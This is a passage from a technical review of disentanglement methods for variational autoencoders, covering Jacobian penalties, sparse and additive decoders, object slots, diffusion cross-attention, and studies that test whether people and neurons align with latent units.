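In the one-row bar from the previous section, separating the maps would harm disentanglement. With both factors standardised, the absolute pixel maps of centre and width are identical, so a code with one unit for each factor has a loss of 1, while an entangled code with one unit per edge has a loss of 0. Position and scale in dSprites also depend on the edges, yet the score went up, and there are several possible reasons for this.

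A dSprites edge is many pixels long, whereas each edge of the bar is a single pixel. An encoder could therefore find the horizontal position of an upright square from the upper halves of its left and right edges, and its size from the lower halves. The two units' maps would then share no pixels, although each unit would still track one factor. This explains how the loss could be harmless, but not why it would help, because two units that mix position and size could divide the edges in the same way.

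Another possibility is that the maps are too coarse to show which pixels the units use, or miss some of them by omitting negative scores. In that case, the loss would have changed something inside the encoder without making the units depend on different pixels.

The loss could also improve the code through side effects. Two units that encode the same factor probably have similar maps, so the loss would discourage duplicates and might free a unit to encode a missing factor. It could also weaken units that contribute little. Either change could raise the score even if position and scale still depended on the same edges.

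Finally, the gain could come partly from selecting the best runs. *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* reports a standard deviation of 0.066 for FactorVAE's score on Shapes3D. If the spread on dSprites were similar and each reported score were the best of ten runs, the scores of two equally good methods would differ by 0.08 or more about one time in seven.

The published results don't show which of these explanations is right. Repeating the experiment with many seeds would show whether the gain is real, and pixel-level attribution would show whether the units use different edges. To test whether the gain is a side effect, one could train other models with a loss that rewards overlap, and if their scores also rose, separation could not be the cause.

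### Penalising the decoder's derivatives

Rhodes and Lee (2021), in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian $L_1$ Regularization*, instead add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the decoder Jacobian's entries. This penalty is lower when each unit changes only a few pixels. They added it because a β-VAE's encoder noise doesn't determine the axes when several columns of the Jacobian have the same length.

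Each image in the main test dataset shows three identical black dots on a white background, and the six factors are the dots' horizontal and vertical positions. By design, moving any dot changes about the same number of pixels, so the β-VAE objective doesn't favor one dot per unit over a mixture. In the example images, a β-VAE with β = 4 mixed the dots, while adding the penalty led to units that each moved mainly one dot.

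Rhodes and Lee scored ten models of each kind with a local version of MIG. They picked a random setting of the factors, generated 10,000 images in which every factor stayed within a chosen distance of that setting, and calculated MIG on those images. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the results. With the distance set to 1 per cent of each factor's range, the penalised models clearly outscored the β-VAEs. Over the full range, the scores did not detectably differ. A unit could move one dot in one part of the dataset and a different dot elsewhere, so it would have no fixed meaning.

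The dataset may partly explain this. The dots are identical, so swapping two of them leaves the image unchanged, and the encoder has no information about which dot the program drew first. No latent unit can therefore always track the first dot, whatever the penalty.

The penalty also can't determine the direction in which a unit moves a dot. For a perfectly round dot on a fine pixel grid, the sum of absolute changes is the same for a small step in any direction. Two units that move the dot diagonally therefore get the same penalty as one that moves it horizontally and one that moves it vertically.

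The method helps only if factors change different pixels in each image, although these pixels can vary from image to image. Rhodes and Lee expect little benefit on MPI3D photographs of a single robot arm, where the main factors affect the same object in the same area. When they tiled four such photographs into one image, the penalty helped separate the four arms. For the bar, the penalty would favour the wrong code, the two edges, because with standardised factors it is 2 for the edges and 2.83 for centre and width.

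### Decoders that ignore most units

In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) build the separation into the decoder. Their sparse VAE learns a mask for each input feature, with one number per latent unit. Before the decoder produces that feature, it multiplies each unit's value by the unit's number in the mask, so a unit whose number is zero can't affect the feature. A prior on the masks pushes most of the numbers close to zero.

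Moran and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this model is identifiable, meaning that with unlimited data it would recover the true factors. Each recovered factor may be stretched or otherwise reshaped, but not mixed with the others. The main assumption is that every factor has at least two anchor features, which are input features that depend on that factor alone and in the same way. Nobody has to know in advance which features are anchors, and the factors can be correlated.

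In a small test with seven input features and two factors with a correlation of 0.6, the model had five latent units. It recovered both factors and set the masks of the three spare units to zero. An ordinary VAE recovered only one of the factors fairly well.

The masks are the same for every example, so each input feature needs a consistent meaning. This is reasonable for gene activity, film ratings or word counts, where a column always refers to the same gene, film or word. Moran and colleagues say it is not reasonable for images, because a pixel has no consistent meaning. In dSprites, every pixel that the shape can reach depends on both position and scale, so none can be an anchor. Training would also be slow, because the model needs one decoder pass per input feature, or 4,096 for each dSprites image.

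### One block of units per object

In object-centric models, a latent unit can affect different pixels in different images. Brady and colleagues give each object a group of latent units, called a slot, and assume that each pixel depends on at most one slot. A slot could still cover two objects under this rule, so they also require objects to be irreducible, meaning that however an object's pixels are divided into two groups, the groups share some information.

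They measure information by the rank of the Jacobian, which is the number of independent ways the pixels can change. For an upright square that can move in two directions and change size, the pixels together have rank 3. The left and right edges have rank 2, because they depend on horizontal position and size. The top and bottom edges also have rank 2, because they depend on vertical position and size. These two ranks add up to more than 3, so the two pairs of edges share information, in this case about size. Every other way of dividing the edges also gives a sum above 3, so the square counts as one object.

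The one-row bar fails this condition. Each edge has rank 1 and the two together have rank 2, so the edges share nothing and count as separate objects.

Brady and colleagues prove that if the images satisfy both conditions, a model recovers the objects, one per slot, when its encoder is invertible and its decoder never uses two slots for the same pixel. The proof assumes that the model has exactly as many latent units as there are factors. A slot that encoded parts of two objects would have to store information that other slots also need, which would take more capacity than the code has. Either the model would then fail to reconstruct the image, or some pixel would depend on two slots.

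The theorem holds for any statistical dependence between objects, but it does not determine what each unit within a slot represents, so the units could mix an object's position and size in any way. Among 180 models trained on artificial data with two, three or five slots, those with both low reconstruction error and little overlap between slots recovered the true slots well.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, relax the rule about shared pixels. Each block of units produces its own image, and the decoder adds these images together:

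$$f(z)=\sum_B f^{(B)}(z_B).$$

An additive decoder produces a separate image from each block of latent units and sums them, so two blocks can contribute to the same pixel, but one block can't change the effect of another. If such a decoder reconstructs the images perfectly, it provably recovers the true blocks, though possibly in a different order and with an invertible transformation inside each block. The proof assumes that the real images are also sums of this kind and that each part responds to its factors in a sufficiently nonlinear way, because in a linear model the blocks could be mixed without changing the images. It also assumes that different settings of a block always produce different images for that block, and that one can move between any two factor settings in the training data without leaving the range of settings it covers.

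They tested this on images of two coloured balls, with ten random starts per model. The table shows how well the learned blocks matched the true ones, where 100 is a perfect match. The first row uses a different score from the other two, so results are comparable only within a row.

| Movement of the balls | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical only | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Both directions, independent | 53.9 | 92.2 |
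| Both directions, dependent | 78.1 | 99.9 |

For the vertical test, the training set contained no images with both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder could still generate such images, because it had learned to draw each ball at every height. For movement in both directions, the dataset excluded images in which one ball hid part of the other. An additive decoder can't model these images, because the pixels where the balls overlap depend on both balls at once and aren't the sum of a separate contribution from each.

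A block can again mix the factors inside it. When each ball moves in two directions, the theorem guarantees a block for each ball, but not separate units for horizontal and vertical position. Blocks of one unit would guarantee separate units only if the image were a sum with one part per factor. The image of the bar is such a sum if the factors are the positions of its two edges, because it equals everything to the right of the left edge minus everything to the right of the right edge. It is not a sum of one part for the centre and one for the width, so an additive decoder would also favour one unit per edge.

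Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, show that both results are cases of one principle, that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. They define the complexity with derivatives of the image:

- With no interaction, two groups of factors never affect the same pixel. This is the rule in the 2023 work on slots.
- With first-order interaction, they can affect the same pixel, but neither changes the other's effect. This is the rule for additive decoders.
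- With second-order interaction, one group can change the other's effect, but that change can't itself depend on any further factor.

The theorems cover all three cases. The data must satisfy one of these limits between concepts, and it must be impossible to split the factors within a concept into two groups that also satisfy that limit. Allowing more complex interactions permits scenes where objects affect each other's appearance, such as a cylinder reflected in a cube. But it also means that factors of one object belong in the same group if they interact in complex ways, as position and scale may.

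To apply this, they trained a VAE with a transformer decoder, whose attention weights control how much each pixel draws on each slot. They penalised interactions between slots through these weights. On two sets of synthetic images, the model separated objects better with the penalty than without it. Early results were comparable to those of models designed specifically for objects.

### Attention maps in diffusion decoders

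*Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) also uses attention, but without a penalty on overlap. Its model, EncDiff, encodes an image as a short list of numbers and uses a separate small network to turn each number into a vector called a concept token. A diffusion model then rebuilds the image from noise. At each location, it uses cross-attention to weigh the tokens and combine their contents. Plotting one token's weights across all locations gives a map for the corresponding latent unit.

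The weights at each location add up to 1, so one token's weight can increase only if another's decreases, but several tokens can share a location. If the tokens for an object's colour and shape each received half the weight everywhere on the object, their maps would be identical there. Yang and colleagues expect such sharing and give colour and shape in Shapes3D as an example of two concepts that apply at the same position. They attribute EncDiff's disentanglement to both the cross-attention and the diffusion process, which limits how much information the model can use at each step.

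*Disentangling Disentangled Representations* extends this design by pulling each unit's values towards cluster centres. It also randomly removes some of the information the decoder gets from the noisy image, which makes the decoder rely more on the units. The table compares both models with FactorVAE, and "DCI" refers to the disentanglement part of that score.

| Model | Shapes3D: FactorVAE score | Shapes3D: DCI | MPI3D-toy: FactorVAE score | MPI3D-toy: DCI |
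|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| EncDiff | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Extended model | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The extended model's maps on Shapes3D highlight the regions that belong to each factor. On MPI3D-toy, a rendered version of the robot-arm dataset, they cover broader areas, even though the model's FactorVAE score is 0.93. This again suggests that units can follow different factors without having compact maps of their own, but the comparison uses only a few example images and doesn't measure how much the maps overlap. Each "unit" in the extended model is also a vector of 32 numbers, which can hold much more information than one coordinate of a β-VAE's code.

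These diffusion models have no identifiability theorem, so there is no exact condition that the data must satisfy. But two units can have distinguishable maps only if the units' factors affect different regions, as floor and wall colour do.

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses EncDiff's tokens to look for spurious attributes, which are properties that a classifier might rely on even though they are irrelevant to its task. The paper describes cross-attention as encouraging tokens to align with distinct spatial features. This is plausible for an object and its background but, as Yang and colleagues point out, an object's colour and shape would still share a region.

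## Using disentangled units to interpret a representation

Two units can depend on the same pixels and have clearly different meanings. In the one-row bar, the units for centre and width depend on the same edge pixels, but changing the centre unit shifts the decoded bar, while changing the width unit stretches it. The decoder can therefore be used alongside the encoder map to interpret a unit. Klein and colleagues developed a procedure for doing this and tried it on handwritten digits and medical images.

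### Naming a unit and checking the name

Klein and colleagues first train a β-TCVAE with ten latent units and β = 10, without labels. They then freeze the encoder and train a small classifier to predict a label, such as the digit, from the means of the units. A person then interprets a prediction in three steps.

1. Change one unit at a time, look at the decoded images and give the unit a name.
2. Calculate how much each pixel contributes to the unit's mean, and check whether this map fits the name.
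3. Calculate how much each unit contributes to the classifier's output, to find out whether the prediction uses the unit.

The last two steps each follow an attribution path, one from image to unit and the other from unit to prediction. The usual path runs directly from image to prediction. For an MNIST image of an 8, the map from this direct path showed that the classifier used the strokes and the empty space on either side of the narrow middle, but it couldn't show whether a stroke mattered because of its curvature or its thickness.

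The traversals suggested clear names for three units, and Klein and colleagues compared each name with the unit's encoder map. Two other units had collapsed.

| Name from the traversal | Positive scores | Negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness | All the white strokes | Empty areas around the strokes |
| Line-likeness | White pixels on the vertical line through the centre | The surrounding area |
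| Tilt to the right | White pixels on the diagonal from lower left to upper right | The other diagonal |

All three maps cover the same digit, so a measure of shared pixels would find a lot of overlap. The units' names fit because of the signs in the maps. A white pixel at the upper left raises the thickness unit and lowers the tilt unit, as one would expect.

Crabbé and van der Schaar were more pessimistic, concluding that disentanglement might not be the right approach for identifying each unit's role from its saliency map. They suggested controlling the maps directly during training. The two conclusions are compatible, because they wanted to identify a unit's factor from the map alone, whereas Klein and colleagues start with a name for the unit and check whether the map contradicts it.

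The second test is much easier to pass. Someone who already believes that a unit controls thickness may accept many different maps as confirmation. The evidence is also qualitative. Klein and colleagues show maps for a handful of images, and in two cases they switched attribution methods to get a clearer picture. They acknowledge that a person can still misinterpret a unit after checking its map. A blind test in which people match shuffled maps to traversals would be more convincing. With three units, guessing would get one pair right on average.

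### Encoded but perhaps not used

Tracing how a classifier's prediction depends on the units can reveal a shortcut, a property that happens to accompany the label in the training data. Klein and colleagues made a dataset in which each of three digits always had its own hue. One unit encoded digit and hue together, and the classifier relied almost entirely on that unit. Nothing in training pushed the encoder to separate the two properties, because they always occurred together. When some training images paired the digits with other hues, the encoder represented more properties and the classifier used them. Accuracy then rose on test images with new combinations of properties. All the classifiers had scored 100 per cent on ordinary validation images, so that score did not reveal the shortcut.

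Klein and colleagues' medical example uses cross-sections of the retina from healthy people and from patients with one of three diseases. Many scans have blank trim marks at the top or bottom that are nearly identical across scans of the same patient, so a classifier could use them to recognise patients instead of disease. For one healthy patient, the map from image to prediction had high scores at the top and bottom, which raised the suspicion that the classifier was using the marks. The traversals showed that one unit encoded the marks along with rotation, and another encoded them less clearly among many other properties. But the prediction depended mostly on two other units, one for the brightness of the outer retinal layer and one for the curvature of the retina. They conclude that the encoder represented the trim marks but the classifier didn't use them.

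This conclusion is plausible but not secure. The classifier's output $f$ depends on the image only through the units, so its gradient for pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu_j}\,\frac{\partial \mu_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

If the classifier ignores the unit for trim marks, that unit's term is zero, so any score at the top and bottom must come from units the classifier does use. The curvature unit could legitimately depend on those areas, since a bent retina extends into them, or it could respond partly to the marks. Attribution from units to prediction can't distinguish these cases because it treats each unit as a whole. The conclusion also comes from a single scan. Averaged over 200 scans, the most important unit was neither of the two that mattered for this patient. Erasing the marks from many scans and checking whether the predictions change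 would show whether the classifier relies on them.

The procedure also reduces accuracy. Klein and colleagues trained classifiers five times per setting on the roughly 2 per cent of images that had labels. The retina figures are balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally.

| Encoder | Handwritten digits | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, β = 1 | 94.8% | 59.7% |
| Frozen, β = 4 | 93.3% | 54.8% |
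| Trained further with the labels | 96.1% | 82.8% |

On the retina scans, freezing the encoder lowered accuracy far more than raising β did. A hospital that wanted the more accurate classifier would have to unfreeze the encoder, and the units might then lose the meanings that made them useful.

The code can omit small details. In a set of chest X-rays, the encoder did not capture the small text markers that other networks had used as a shortcut. A classifier given only the code can't use such markers, but a network trained directly on the images can, so examining one model's units can't rule out that another model uses a shortcut.

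### Whether people can operate the units

This whole procedure depends on the first step, in which a person has to understand what a unit does. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this understanding in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, using a task in which people operate all the units at once. The screen shows a target image, a starting image and a slider for each latent unit. Moving a slider immediately changes the decoded image, which the person tries to match to the target. On dSprites, the two images had to agree on 90 per cent of the active pixels, and people could skip a task after 30 seconds. On MNIST, the images had to agree on 75 per cent, and people could skip after 45 seconds.

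They recruited 15 people online for each condition. For dSprites they compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a decoder whose inputs were the true factors. For MNIST they added a β-TCVAE, a semi-supervised β-TCVAE with a separate control for the digit, and InfoGAN, a disentanglement method that isn't a VAE. Every model in the table has five units.

| Dataset | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Tasks completed |
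|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | – | – | 38% |
| MNIST | VAE | – | – | 40% |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | – | – | 51% |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | – | – | 62% |
| MNIST | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | – | – | 73% |

On dSprites, people did better when the units were more disentangled, although they left a quarter of the tasks unsolved even with the true factors. One participant found that two of the VAE's units moved the shape diagonally, which was confusing and led to more trial and error. In interviews, people who understood the units described choosing the right slider and direction in advance. Those who didn't moved the sliders one after another and watched the agreement score.

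The MNIST results are weaker evidence for disentanglement without labels. The gap between 40 per cent for the VAE and 62 per cent for the β-TCVAE is only about twice its standard error, and Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so a few gaps of this size could appear by chance. The β-TCVAE also had the largest reconstruction error, which suggests its sliders could produce fewer different images and left people with less to search through. Ross and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because the semi-supervised model could produce a wider range of images and people still did better with it.

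They also tried a simpler test that resembles the way researchers usually read traversals. People saw a traversal or a set of examples for one unit, then judged whether that unit was low, medium or high in a new image. This test didn't reliably separate the good models from the bad ones. When people worked from examples on a dataset of curves that each combined a straight line and a sine wave, they were right 81 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and 65 per cent with the true factors. Interviews showed that this was because people matched the pictures by eye without working out what the unit meant. Reading a traversal correctly is therefore poor evidence that someone understands the unit.

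The names people gave to units were also inconsistent. In a smaller study with ten students, half worked with five-unit models and could name the sliders. Their names for one β-TCVAE unit were "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0". Their names for the semi-supervised model's digit control all meant the same thing, but that model had learned the digit from labelled examples.

### Comparing units with neurons

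Neuroscientists have evaluated single latent units by comparing them with single neurons. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) used recordings of 159 neurons from a face-selective area in two macaques that had viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs and tested, for each neuron, whether a single latent unit could predict its response.

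For each neuron, they fitted a regression that predicts its firing rate from all the units and favours solutions with few nonzero weights. If $p_d$ is unit $d$'s share of the weights and there are $D$ units, the neuron's alignment score is

$$1+\sum_d p_d\log_D p_d,$$

as Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, an earlier version of the study, define it. The total is an average that gives more weight to neurons with larger regression weights. A neuron that needs only one unit scores 1, and a neuron that draws equally on all of them scores 0. With three units and shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.42. This is the completeness part of DCI with neurons in place of factors.

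The β-VAEs had higher alignment scores than every other model tested, including ordinary VAEs, PCA, ICA, two face classifiers and a face model based on 80 hand-placed landmarks. They scored about as high as small groups of the neurons themselves. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, the scores dropped sharply. This result is the most informative about whether the choice of axes matters, because the mixtures carry much the same kind of information as the neurons but along different directions. Across 400 β-VAEs, alignment correlated at 0.96 with a disentanglement score that needs no labels, and the relationship held among models with the same β.

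The comparison somewhat favoured the β-VAEs, because Higgins and colleagues kept the 51 most disentangled out of 400 but chose the ordinary VAEs by how well they met their training objective. Alignment also doesn't measure how much of a neuron's activity the units explain. A single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much variance as 50 dimensions of the landmark model did for only about 10 per cent of the neurons. Higgins and colleagues say that the few units their models learned can't describe faces fully, and blame the small dataset. None of the measures involves pixels, so a unit and a neuron could respond alike to these faces while depending on different parts of them.

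Higgins and colleagues also tested whether people agree on what the units mean. Three hundred people watched traversals of 11 units and chose a label for each from 17 options, such as age, smiling or "none of the above". On average, 32.1 per cent chose the most popular label for a unit, compared with 11.8 per cent expected by chance. The figure ranged from 10.9 to 70.5 per cent across units. Higgins and colleagues take this to confirm that people can interpret the units. But two randomly chosen people would agree on a label less than a third of the time on average, although some disagreements were between close options such as eye size and eye distance. For units like these, one person's guess would be an unreliable starting point for Klein and colleagues' procedure.

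Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, trained a FactorVAE with 24 units on photographs of faces and used it to predict brain scans of four people. The researchers themselves named 16 of the units, calling three of them "hair" and giving one the double name "lighting/face width". The other eight seemed to mix several properties or had no clear meaning, yet they helped to identify which face a person was looking at, with better than chance accuracy. These eight added little to what the named units already revealed about identity, but anyone who interprets a model only through its named units may still miss relevant information.

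### Judging units when nobody knows the factors

Most of the disentanglement scores described earlier require the true factors, which are rarely known for real data. Higgins and colleagues used Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, which instead compares models trained from different random seeds. It assumes that disentangled codes resemble one another, apart from the order and signs of their units, while entangled codes differ from run to run. But different runs could produce similar entangled codes if a dataset consistently favours the wrong axes, as the altered images of Zietlow and colleagues were designed to do.

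Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, instead measure which features each unit changes. Their March preprint covers images and tabular data. The method encodes an item, varies one unit in small steps while holding the others fixed, decodes each step, and records the variance of every output feature. For small steps, this variance is roughly the square of the corresponding entry in the decoder Jacobian times the variance of the steps. Averaging the variances over all items gives a table with a row for each unit and a column for each feature.

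Much of their practical advice applies to any traversal. A fixed range, such as −3 to 3 for every image, can fail to show what a unit does if the image's code lies far from zero, so they recommend centring the range on that code. They also train the model several times and match the units across runs before combining results, because unit 3 in one run may correspond to unit 7 in another.

Lang and colleagues summarise how well separated the units are in a single number, the latent space separation index, which also draws on a second method based on regression. They report that it agrees well with scores that use known factors, but call it a surrogate for use when the factors are unknown. A surrogate of this kind could go wrong for the one-row bar. Squaring removes the signs, so the rows for centre and width are proportional. One unit per edge would therefore score better on an index of separation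 calculated from this table, even if a person considers centre and width to be the factors.

Averaging over the dataset is also a problem for images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning, unlike a column in a table of patient records. For dSprites, the rows for position and scale would both be spread over many pixels. The method is therefore better suited to tables, or to images in which every object stays in the same place.

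A property people care about may not have a unit of its own. In *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy*, Alphonse and Scaife (2026) trained a β-VAE on images of radio galaxies and found that a β of 2.3 gave a good balance between reconstruction and disentanglement. Astronomers divide these galaxies into two main classes, depending on whether the distance between the brightest regions on either side of the centre is less than half the galaxy's total length (the first class) or more than half (the second). Alphonse and Scaife found that class changed gradually across the latent space and did not correspond to any one unit.

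Even perfect disentanglement could produce this pattern. Suppose one unit encoded the distance between the bright regions and another encoded the total length. Two galaxies of length 5, with distances of 2 and 3, would have distance-to-length ratios of 0.4 and 0.6 and so belong to different classes. But a galaxy with a distance of 3 and a length of 8 would have a ratio of 0.375 and belong to the first galaxy's class. Neither unit determines the class alone, so traversing the units one at a time would not reveal a "class unit". Training a classifier on all the units and then attributing its output to each unit, as Klein and colleagues do, would show that it combines the two.

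For their main application, which did not require naming the units, Alphonse and Scaife used the β-VAE's reconstructions as extra variations of each galaxy when training a second network. Classification improved when they combined these with ordinary changes such as rotations.
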